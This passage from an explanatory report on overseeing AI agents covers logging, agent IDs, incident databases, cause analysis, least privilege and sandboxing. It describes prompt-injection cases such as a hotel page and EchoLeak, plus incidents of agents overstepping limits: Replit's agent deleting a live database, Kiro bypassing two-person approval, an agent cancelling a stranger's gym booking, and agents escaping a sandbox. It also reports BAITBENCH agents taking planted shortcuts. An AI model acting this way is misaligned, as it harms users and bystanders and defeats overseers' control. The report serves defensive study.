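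Besides matching monitoring to the stakes, Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies record less detail in general. They say engineering budgets now drive decisions about what to monitor, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors. They cite network security, where companies learned to keep a sample of traffic, such as one packet in a thousand. Sampling can reveal changes in overall activity, but a one-in-a-thousand sample would almost certainly miss a single transfer that a customer later disputes. For actions such as payments and deletions, a short record of every action would be better than a full record of a few. Investigators may need more detail, depending on the incident.

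Sorting agents by risk is also difficult, and what an agent can access is a better guide than its intended job. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract a user's sensitive files by sending an email. A company that sorted agents by intended job might have put such an assistant in the lowest risk tier. A meeting summariser with access to confidential files should likewise get closer attention than one without.

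Deciding how long to keep logs is also difficult. *Visibility into AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that hires staff for a company over a long period. Bias in its choices might become apparent only from many decisions at many companies, perhaps after the agent had stopped running. But business customers often pay for assurances that providers will not keep their data. Under one such arrangement, Google deleted logs after 72 hours.

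### Privacy and anonymity

If people use agents to shop, bank and write to friends, logs of what those agents do will reveal much about their users' lives. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that websites could use a long-lasting ID to follow an agent from site to site, as they now follow people with cookies, and that advertisers or political campaigns could target the agent to influence its user. A government could also force the company running the agent to reveal who the user is. Chan and colleagues suggest giving most parties only aggregate figures and releasing identities only for a compelling need. These rules would limit routine access but offer little protection against a government that ignores them.

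Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose avoiding identification. A bot's operator would register with an organisation called an anchor, which might check that the operator is a real company or charge it $100. The bot could then prove to a website that it holds a credential from that anchor without revealing which member it is. The site could still limit how many requests each bot makes to prevent overload, but it could not ban a particular bot or check what one had done, because the credential would not let it link a bot's visits. The draft is early and has had little security analysis.

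Anonymous credentials would suit agents that only read public pages, but not a bank that needs to trace a payment. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs in areas such as large financial transactions and contact with people, rather than IDs everywhere. Agents could therefore use anonymous credentials for reading and traceable IDs for payments.

### Small developers and bad actors

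Signing a request takes little computing power, and Meunier and Major argue that it is easier for small developers than buying and maintaining their own block of IP addresses. Getting websites to admit an agent may be harder. Website owners can admit OpenAI's Cloud browser by selecting its name in a menu from Akamai or Cloudflare. Someone running OpenClaw at home could sign requests just as correctly, but a site that admits only agents it recognises would still reject them. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that such policies could push people towards a few large companies' agents.

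Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues the certificates websites use for secure connections. This would help fraudsters as much as hobbyists, because an automated service cannot examine every applicant's character. Stricter vetting also has problems. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One analysis found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

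People who intend harm can decline an ID. A missing signature doesn't expose them, because people's ordinary browsers don't sign requests either, and the IETF's working group has excluded methods of telling unsigned bots from humans. A bank could refuse large transfers from agents without an ID, but it would also have to detect agents that pose as people. Criminals could also borrow or steal IDs. *IDs for AI Systems* therefore advises against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, since doing so could lead to false accusations against its owner. Attackers who run their own agents are even harder to trace.

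IDs are more promising when the user means no harm. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a hypothetical agent that searches for recommendations on many websites, malfunctions while its user is not watching, and starts flooding discussion forums with messages. One forum could block the agent, but it would carry on elsewhere. If several forums reported the same ID to the company running the agent, the company could shut the agent down everywhere and tell the user.

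## The case for collecting and investigating incidents

An identifier can help a company find and shut down a malfunctioning agent, but it does not show what went wrong, so another agent built from the same parts may fail in the same way. Supporters of incident reporting want organisations to record when AI systems cause harm or nearly do, and then investigate why.

Proponents of incident reporting take aviation as their model, where investigators study close calls as well as crashes. According to the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harm involving AI, these investigations are part of the reason deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Aircraft and training also improved over that period, so the figure does not measure the effect of investigation alone.

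The argument carries over to agents because tests cover only the failures that somebody thought to test for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that tests before release can miss: behaviour that emerges only in use, new attacks, and unplanned uses. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence by comparing its 487 public records of agent-related events with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for prompt injection. The test cases covered three of the registry's 12 attack surfaces (the parts of a system where trouble can enter), and every case began with an attacker. In 92 of the registry's records, the system failed without an attacker. InjecAgent's makers set out to test attacks, so the gap is not a flaw in their work, but a developer who relied on such tests would miss failures like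 these.

### What counts as an incident

Aviation has clear definitions of accidents and incidents. AI does not, and the main collections of AI incidents each use their own.

The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and near harm to people, property or the environment if an AI system played an important part. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The OECD's definition is stricter. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counts an event as an incident only if it caused actual harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) collection uses a definition, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, that covers sudden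 disruptions, losses, emergencies or crises that become public and cause or could cause harm. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on a definition as of July 2025 and adopted a broad one that includes events that could have caused harm but did not.

A hypothetical near miss shows the effect of these differences. A company's invoice-paying agent reads a forged invoice and orders the bank to transfer $40,000 to a fraudster. In one version, a bank clerk finds the payment odd and cancels it. In another, the agent's own payment limit blocks the order.

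| Definition | The bank clerk stops the payment | The agent's payment limit stops it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident (near harm) | Usually not an incident |
| OECD | Hazard | Probably a hazard |
| AIAAIC | Incident, if it becomes public and counts as a disruption or emergency | The same, but it is less likely to become public |
| Wei and Heim | Incident (near miss) | Incident (near miss) |

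The AI Incident Database treats the two versions differently because its editors count near harm only when something outside the system prevented the damage. This rule is sensible for a public archive, which would otherwise fill up with reports of safeguards working, but it would be a poor rule for the company. If the limit blocks forged payments every week, the agent is easy to fool, and it may eventually pay a forged invoice that falls just below the limit.

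The collections also treat demonstrations differently. Kumar and colleagues include EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that an attacker could exploit by email, in their registry but mark it as demonstrated because they found no documented harm to a customer. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, such a finding is normally an "issue" and is not counted as an incident.

Public sources often contain too little detail to apply even a settled definition. When coders labelled 100 early records in the AI Incident Database, they marked 41 as harm and 15 as near misses, and could not classify the other 44.

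### How to find the cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the pilot's error to the conditions and management decisions behind it. For agents, they propose three categories of cause:

- System factors stay the same wherever the agent runs. They include the model's training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the harness.
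- Contextual factors belong to a particular use. They include the wording of the task, the tools available and the information the agent came across.
- Cognitive errors are breakdowns in how the agent handled its inputs. The agent may overlook something, misread it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly.

System and contextual factors make a cognitive error more likely, and the error leads to the incident. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the four kinds of error with a coding agent that has to add payments to a website. The agent might overlook existing code, fail to realise that subscriptions need repeat billing, build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available, or leave out error handling. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to refer only to observable behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

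An investigator needs three kinds of evidence to tell these causes apart. The first is activity logs, which should cover each part of the harness as well as the model. The second is system documentation and access, which show how the developers built the agent and what they changed recently, and let the investigator run the agent again. The third is information on what each tool could do, which accounts it could reach and what errors it returned.

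### One attack, cause by cause

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three hotels. One hotel's web page contains hidden instructions to forward the user's recent emails to an outside address, and the agent follows them. Several causes are possible, and more than one may apply.

| Possible cause | Category | Record that would confirm it | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page contained hidden instructions | Contextual | The page text as the agent received it, in the activity log | Whoever keeps the harness's log; the model provider, until it deletes its copy |
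| The agent could read and send email, which the task did not require | Contextual | Tool information: the list of tools, permissions and accounts | The user or deployer who granted them; the agent developer, if they were defaults |
| The harness did not filter the page or check outgoing mail | System | The harness's own logs, code and change history | The agent developer |
| The model's training did not prepare it to resist such text | System | Documents on training and testing | The model provider |
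| The agent took the hidden text for the user's request | Cognitive (understanding) | The model's written reasoning, in the activity log | The model provider; the developer or deployer, if they receive and store it |
| The agent identified the text as coming from the page and obeyed it anyway | Cognitive (decision-making) | The same | The same |

The email service also has a record of what the agent sent and where, which would prove the leak but not show what caused it. The hotel's website is a poor source because the attacker may have removed the text by the time anyone looks.

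The number of organisations an investigator must approach depends on the product. OpenAI would hold most of these records for ChatGPT Agent, but for a HubSpot agent, HubSpot, its customer and OpenAI would each hold some.

An investigator can tell from the log that the hidden text arrived before the agent sent the emails, but not that the text caused the agent to send them. To check, the investigator could run the same model version with the same settings on the page with and without the hidden text. They could repeat each test several times, because a model's output varies. The need to match versions and settings is one reason Ezell and colleagues want developers to record them. The last two rows of the table are the hardest to tell apart, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

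Incidents can sometimes be prevented without settling that question. If the agent had been unable to send email, it could not have sent the message, however the model interpreted the text. Confirming a cause also shows who can act on it. The user can remove a permission, the developer can add a filter, and the provider can change the training.

Logs may also be deleted before investigators ask for them. In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. It had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing. A user who discovered the leak after six weeks might find that the provider had already deleted its copy. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs for longer when an agent handles money or personal accounts. They also recommend including only redacted extracts in the incident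 report and giving investigators the full logs on request.

They tried their method on EchoLeak using public information. They could tell that Copilot's harness had neither caught the malicious email nor blocked the outgoing data, but not whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request or had recognized the difference and complied anyway. They also had too little information to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

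The framework's three categories for agents leave out supervision and the organisation. These are a strength of the aviation method, which covers them in two of its four levels. The framework lists "excessive tool access" as a contextual factor, for example, but does not prompt an investigator to ask which manager approved the access and why.

### What the databases hold on agents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIAAIC held 2,249 records and the AI Incident Database held 1,505 on 17 June 2026. The AI Incident Database total is about twice the 750 that *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported less than two years earlier. Most of these records do not involve agents. Wang and colleagues searched both collections for agent products, tags and titles, read the sources behind 950 candidates and kept 695.

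That total depends on a broad definition of an agent, which includes systems that do little on their own, such as the Bing chatbot that declared its love for a journalist in 2023, one of the paper's opening examples. But the search also missed some cases. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had not selected and found that 23 qualified. If the rest are similar, the search missed roughly 230 across the two collections.

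The collections also overlap little. AIAAIC had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the AI Incident Database had 16, but only six appeared in both, so anyone who consulted just one would miss many cases.

Kumar and colleagues built their registry specifically for agents, from 17 kinds of source that include security advisories and court records as well as news. It runs to early September 2026, and how an event came to light largely determines whether it involved harm:

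| How the event came to light | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported to the company responsible | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

In 336 of the 487 records, a generative AI system acted as an agent, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. One website, embracethered.com, was the first source for 75 of the 336, none of which involved actual harm. Without those 75 records, the share with harm would rise to 31%. The percentage depends on which sources the collection includes, so it does not measure the danger of using an agent.

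Individual cases are more informative. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a business's live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The agent then generated a message stating that it had acted "without permission". The message is consistent with what happened, but it is also generated text, so it does not establish why the agent deleted the database.

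In the same year, according to Wang and colleagues, Amazon's Kiro agent was working on a bug with an engineer's elevated access rights when it bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, affecting customers who had never used the agent. The most useful question may be why the agent had those access rights, a kind of question the framework leaves out.

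A case at Meta in March 2026 shows how little public information there can be about an incident. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes how an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer without approval, the answer was wrong, and an employee followed it. Company and user data were then open for almost two hours to staff who were not authorised to see them. Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* broke the story using internal communications. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

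The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1471*, consists of a cautious summary and one press article, with no logs or system details. It does not show whether the agent posted because of a setting in its harness, because it misread its instructions, or because nobody had told it to ask first, and these causes have different remedies.

The OECD's monitor, which uses language models to sort news stories, labelled the same event an incident. The machine-written explanation in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) refers to agents attacking company systems and stealing data, details that seem to come from other cases in the same article. The explanation also attributes the breach to agents acting on their own, although an employee made the change that exposed the data. The label may still be right, but the explanation for it is unreliable.

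Wang and colleagues found the same lack of detail throughout their 695 cases. They sorted the failures into 12 types, found all 12 at both low and high autonomy, and concluded that approval steps alone do not prevent them. They think the deployer's configuration of the agent matters more, because it determines what people can see, stop and undo. But the reports rarely recorded approval settings, background operation or the range of actions open to the agent, so the researchers could divide the cases only into two broad bands of autonomy. Their conclusion is plausible, but testing it properly would require the missing details.

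### Why the counts cannot become rates

Press reports are a skewed sample of incidents. Atherton and McGregor warn that their database probably has too many cases from wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language media, and too few from inside private organisations. The Meta case became public because a journalist obtained internal communications. A similar mistake at an accountancy firm would probably not make the news. A deleted database was news in 2025, but journalists may stop covering such accidents if they become routine. The number of reported incidents could then fall even as the harm grows.

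Automated collection introduces errors of its own. The OECD system gathers articles about an event for four days and is likely to treat later articles as a separate event, so a long-running story could be counted more than once.

Even a complete list of harms would not show how dangerous an agent is without a measure of how much people use it. The number of records depends on three quantities multiplied together:

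records = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that become public

Two hypothetical agents show how misleading the result can be. Agent A is a famous consumer product, and a few firms use agent B in their back offices.

| | Tasks | Harms per million tasks | Total harms | Share made public | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 million | 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Agent B | 10 million | 5 | 50 | 2% | 1 |

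B is five times as dangerous per task but has a twentieth of the records. Comparisons over time have the same problem. The AI Incident Database roughly doubled in size in under two years, but the number of people using agents such as Codex grew much faster, so we can't tell from the growth in records whether agents are becoming more dangerous, less dangerous or neither.

In Kumar and colleagues' data, actual harm occurred in 8% of the records about agents that need approval and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This difference is weak evidence against autonomy because the two groups contain different mixes of records. The approval group has only two records of attacks or failures in real use, compared with 33 in the fully autonomous group. The rest of the approval group consists of reported flaws and demonstrations, which hardly ever involve harm, whatever the agent's autonomy.

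Analysts can calculate aviation deaths per passenger mile because airlines count passengers and miles. The nearest equivalent for agents is the usage data that model providers hold, but Anthropic, for example, cannot count its customers' agents or tell whether an action had any effect. NASA collects voluntary reports of aviation safety problems, but states that they cannot show how often such problems occur or whether they are becoming more common. The comparison with aviation therefore supports collecting incidents to learn about causes, but gives no reason to expect a ranking of agents by safety.

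### The missing near misses

Near misses are valuable because they reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt, and in most fields they are much more common than accidents. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI. The effect is visible in Kumar and colleagues' registry, where only 5 of the 92 failures without an attacker ended without harm. The number is probably this low because people rarely publicise failures that caused no harm, since agents are very unlikely to do damage in 95% of their failures.

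Developers could not fill the gap with automatic alarms alone. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running a service, so the share could be quite different for agents that send a wrong payment or delete the wrong file. The study also covers only detected incidents. Still, an alarm triggered by errors and slow responses will not go off when an agent completes the wrong task quickly and without errors, and the person affected may be the only one who knows.

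Someone who notices an incident needs somewhere to report it. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety frameworks of 11 AI companies and found that six explicitly describe a reporting channel, though the others may have one that their frameworks don't mention. Outside the companies, the choice is confusing: slides from a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, show about 23 organisations in incident reporting and seven more that deal specifically with AI or algorithmic incidents.

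These bodies also have no common template for incident reports, and Sidhu and colleagues compare three that differ widely. The European Commission's draft mainly covers the product and version involved, the OECD's covers the setting and the system's autonomy, and one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology includes a request for technical documents such as system cards. Reports of the same leak on these three templates could therefore have little in common, and nobody could search all of them for a detail such as whether the agent had permission to send email.

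Sidhu and colleagues propose that incident reports be completed in stages. Reporters would first be asked only for what they can reasonably know, and would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. Later versions would keep the same reference number. In the hotel example, the user could report the product, the date and the strange message in the sent folder, and the developer could add the harness's logs a week later.

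The second stage is the weak point because the developer has little to gain from publishing evidence of its own mistake. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests two remedies for the United States. The first is a mandatory repository under federal oversight, whose staff could investigate first-hand reports. The second is a reporting channel that removes names, so that engineers can describe failures in detail without fear for their jobs. The channel would be easier to start and would suit near misses, where there is no victim to compensate, but investigators could not request logs without knowing which company was involved.

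## The case for limiting agents and protecting their targets instead

Andrew, an Australian who works in the AI industry, asked his OpenClaw agent to book him into a popular morning gym class. The agent booked places months further ahead than the gym allowed. When Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, asked whether he could move up, the agent removed the person in first place and then found it could not put them back. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) quotes the agent's message telling Andrew he was now third.

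An incident report could only have come after the stranger had lost the place. Anthropic, whose model the agent used, received the prompts but would have had to recognise and block the cancellation within seconds. It would have been simpler to fix the gym's software, which, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, did not check whether a cancellation came from the member who had made the booking. That check would have stopped Andrew's agent, and anyone else who tried the same thing, even if nobody knew the agent existed.

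Some people think that restricting what each agent can access and strengthening the systems agents act on deserve more effort than monitoring. Anyone can assemble an agent and run it unobserved, so monitoring will never cover them all.

### Resilience over central control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the broadest version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They point out that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether the email is for marketing or for phishing, a scam that tricks people into giving up passwords. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing regardless of who or what wrote the email.

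Narayanan and Kapoor call their strategy resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which restricts who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open-weight models. Nonproliferation gives control to governments and model providers, while resilience usually leaves it with the deployers and users closest to the task. They expect people to get around such restrictions because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. Like Staufer and colleagues, they worry about many products relying on one model, and they compare the danger to the worms that spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

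A follow-up essay from May 2026, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, puts the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at no more than a few months. Restrictions could therefore give defenders a little time, which they would still need to use to improve their defences.

Neither essay opposes monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend audits, monitoring of how people use AI, and mandatory reports of harmful events. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a stronger objection, that monitoring is "the wrong frame entirely", but don't name anyone who holds it. Most of the security researchers who favour limits also want monitoring, so the practical disagreement is about which should come first.

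The argument for resilience also does not depend on AI being a normal technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects that premise but accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders cannot safely slow down while attackers speed up.

### An assistant that can draft payments but not send them

The main way to restrict an agent is least privilege. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) defines this as granting only the rights a task requires and withdrawing any extra rights as soon as the action that needed them ends.

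Suppose a small business uses an agent to read invoices and prepare payments. If the agent has the owner's full bank login, it can pay anyone. With narrower access, it can draft a payment, but the bank sends the money only after the owner approves it from a separate account. The bank has to enforce this limit, because telling the agent never to send money works only if the model follows the instruction every time.

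*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) treats the model as an untrusted component and proposes that ordinary software outside it enforce the rules. A model that refuses 99% of forbidden actions still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit, whereas a bank account that doesn't permit outgoing transfers blocks every one.

As a second measure, the business could isolate the agent in a sandbox that contains only the invoices and a connection to the bank. If a forged invoice carried hidden instructions to copy the customer list, the agent could not follow them because the list would be outside the sandbox.

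It can be hard to know which permissions are dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and the ability to send information out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a similar design rule, under which an unsupervised agent should do at most two of three things in one session: process untrusted input, reach sensitive systems or data, and change things or communicate externally. The payment assistant already does the first two when it reads strangers' invoices and sees the company's account, so it needs the owner's approval before it can pay anyone.

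That approval protects the owner only if the owner checks carefully. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and users of Claude Code accept 93% of its approval prompts. The owner might well approve a draft based on a convincing forgery. The bank can add its own protections, such as a spending limit, a check that the payee's name matches the account, and a delay on first payments to new accounts. These would also help against human fraudsters, which is much of the appeal of protecting the target.

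### How well limits work

Tests suggest that limiting agents can stop most attacks but not all. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent could act directly and 7.7% of the time under a full set of controls. With every control except the sandbox, 30.8% succeeded, so the sandbox stopped three-quarters of the attacks that the other controls let through. Christodorescu and colleagues report that Progent, a system that checks each tool call against written rules, cut attack success from 41.2% to 2.2% on standard tests while the agent remained useful.

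These are large improvements, but at a 7.7% success rate, about one attack in 13 still works. Willison dismisses products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because that is a failing grade in web security. By the same standard, the full set of controls in the first test would fail. A business could still accept that rate if the agent had little access, since a successful attack would then do limited damage.

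Writing the right rules is harder than enforcing them. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs. An agent has no fixed purpose beyond the user's latest request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on a particular item in GitLab, a website where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that item and write in its comment box, and should have no other access. If the user then asks for a summary of the same item, the agent only needs to read it. Someone or something has to work out the right permissions for every request, and the user may know nothing about security. They quote OpenAI's advice to enable only the connectors needed for the current task, but this leaves the work to the user.

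Agents that operate a browser are particularly difficult to restrict because they act through clicks and keystrokes, and the same click could open a menu or make a purchase. Instead of restricting clicks, one research system checks the messages that the browser sends to the website, which show more clearly what the agent is trying to do. However, the system needs information from the website's developers.

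Responsibility for isolation also varies by product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns it to whoever controls the product that people use. This is the agent developer, or the model provider if the provider sells the agent. Otherwise, the deployer and the cloud platform are responsible. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home would have to set up the isolation themselves.

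A sandbox can also fail. According to the commentary site AI Central, OpenAI's agents escaped from one during a test in July 2026 through a previously unknown software flaw and spent three days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately disabled some safety systems for the test, so the incident is weak evidence about ordinary products, but it shows that even a leading company can fail to isolate its agents. The three days also suggest that monitoring did not help stop the agents quickly.

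### Who bears the cost of oversight

Another argument against relying on reporting and audits is that they favour large companies, because much of the cost is fixed. For example, a hypothetical $200,000 audit would take 20% of the annual revenue of a developer that earns $1 million, but 0.002% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion.

AI Central makes this argument in an unsigned commentary on the proposals that followed the Hugging Face breach. Those proposals included mandatory audits, incident reports and outside evaluators stationed inside AI companies. AI Central argues that leading companies can absorb the costs and that the new rules would protect their market position. It also objects that none of the proposals deals with sandboxing, which failed in the breach.

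The commentary gives no cost figures, and it overstates its case by claiming that developers of open-weight models cannot host evaluators because they have no central organisation. This may be true of some volunteer projects, but companies such as DeepSeek also publish open-weight models and could host an evaluator as easily as other companies of their size.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who are better known, hold a related view but apply it to different rules. They argue that licences and restrictions on open models would reduce competition and concentrate the market. They also object to making model developers responsible for risks that depend on how others use the model. However, they support transparency requirements and incident reporting, so they do not oppose reporting duties in general.

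Lawmakers could reduce the burden by exempting small developers or requiring less of them. A short incident form would cost much less than a resident evaluator. Exemptions would leave gaps, though, since a small project can gain many users, as OpenClaw did.

Resilience has costs too, many of which fall on organisations that have never built an agent. The gym would have had to pay for better booking software. In their follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and that governments have invested too little in protecting them. They attribute this partly to how many bodies would have to cooperate, whereas restricting a few AI companies takes only one decision. This seriously weakens their case, because a gym or a school has less money and expertise than a model provider.

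### Failures that nobody foresaw

Srikumar and Nguyen reply that limits alone "assume you can predict failures", and that monitoring exists for the failures nobody predicted. The gym case partly supports them. After it became public, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised people to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Andrew probably thought he was doing that, because booking a gym class seems low-risk. The directorate also advised people to review and approve an agent's actions, which would have been more useful if the agent had asked before it removed the stranger.

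The case also weakens one of the reassurances in *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that, when told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. They predict that its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. Careful companies do adopt technology this way, but a person at home can give an agent access to a website, a mailbox or a bank account without a trial period.

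Monitoring can also fail to detect misuse carried out through an agent with too much access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. No alert sounds, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. A log of valid logins would not help because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential does not establish what the agent is permitted to do.

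The six agencies conclude that organisations should use narrow permissions, isolation and continuous monitoring together. Isolation can make monitoring more reliable. The agencies advise running agents where they cannot alter their own logs, because an investigator can't rely on a record the agent could have changed. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) likewise lists sandboxing and least privilege alongside monitoring and, where appropriate, logs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a consensus for combining several independent controls.

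Defenders also need to know what they are defending against. A bank that sets a delay on new payees has to guess how quickly and how often attackers' agents will try to move money. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves complain about a "striking dearth of knowledge" of how attackers use AI. Better information would have to come from some form of monitoring, such as providers' studies of misuse, investigations or reports from victims. A resilience programme could work without a complete register of agents, but it would still need this evidence to decide which protections to pay for.

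### Whether organisations manage either

Many organisations have not decided who should monitor their AI. Cisco's *2026 Splunk State of Observability*, published on 20 October, surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering professionals. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined owner for monitoring AI, and 42% said their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible. Although 85% considered it important to see when an AI system makes things up, only 58% said their organisation could monitor this effectively.

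Cisco owns Splunk, which sells monitoring software, so it benefits if companies think they need more monitoring. The questions also concern AI in general, and respondents judged their own organisations. Still, a missing owner is fairly simple for an employee to report, and it would undermine any plan that relies on deployers to keep and read logs.

The reported results do not cover permissions or sandboxes, so they do not show whether organisations are any better at limiting agents. Other evidence is mixed. Most tool calls in Anthropic's API sample appeared to come from agents with some safeguard, but many people had left OpenClaw open to the internet. An organisation that cannot say who monitors its agents may not know who sets their permissions either.

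### Facts that would favour each side

Better evidence on four questions would help to decide where the next dollar or hour should go.

| Question | Answer that would favour limits and protected targets | Answer that would favour monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What access did agents use when they caused harm? | Mostly access that the task did not require | Mostly access that the task did require |
| When do monitors notice a problem? | Usually after the damage | Usually in time to stop or reverse it |
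| Do limits last in daily use? | Deployers keep them narrow | Deployers widen them, or approve requests without reading |
| What does each measure cost small organisations? | Audits and reports cost more than secure settings | Secure settings cost more than audits and reports |

The first question matters most, and incident investigators could answer it by recording each agent's permissions and which of them its task required. The reports that Wang and colleagues studied rarely included these details. On the third question, Anthropic's data give some reason for concern, since experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals more often than newcomers did.

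## Does testing the model show what the agent can do?

How tightly to limit an agent depends partly on what it can do. Evaluators could test the few models that nearly all prominent agents use and assume the results apply to every agent built on them. Or they could test each agent as its users run it, which would take thousands of tests, mostly of products whose makers have published no evaluations. The evidence so far suggests that model tests are a good way to estimate the most that agents built on a model could do and how easily hostile text fools the model. But they are a poor guide to how well a particular agent does its job or how much damage it causes when it fails.

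A hypothetical six-person firm has an agent that answers an online shop's customers and issues refunds. The firm wrote its own harness and pays a large provider for the model. It would save weeks of work if it could rely on someone else's tests of the model.

### The case for testing a few models

Part of an agent's security depends on its model, and *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure that part separately. Because the harness resends the whole text at every call, an evaluator can recreate any moment in an agent's work with a single prompt, without building the agent. The paper calls such a moment a threat snapshot, which contains everything the model would receive at that point, a place to insert an attacker's text, and a rule for scoring the reply. In one example, a coding assistant reads a file that an attacker has altered, and the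 score depends on whether the model adds a malicious package to the code.

The researchers wrote snapshots for ten applications, each with three levels of defence, and turned them into an online game. The 947 people they recruited submitted 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers kept the 210 strongest and tried each one five times at every level on 34 models, which produced 3,150 replies per model. Weaker attacks would have made the models look safer. The attacks they released publicly averaged 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.56 for the 210 they held back.

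Larger models were no more secure than smaller ones, but letting a model reason before it answered usually made it more secure. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure at all three levels of defence, which suggests that a developer could use such a ranking to choose a model before settling on the defences. But the levels differed only in the instructions and in whether the same model also acted as a judge, so the result may not hold for defences outside the model. Rankings also changed with the type of attack, so the refund firm would need scores for attacks like those it expects in customers' messages, not the overall score.

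Some tendencies also seem to stay with a model when its harness changes. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that let them skip the work. GPT-5.4 took the shortcuts in 50.9% of runs in its usual harness and 58.0% in a shared one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) summarises a much larger study that ran six models in four configurations. That study found that the harness had little effect on safety scores when the question format stayed the same.

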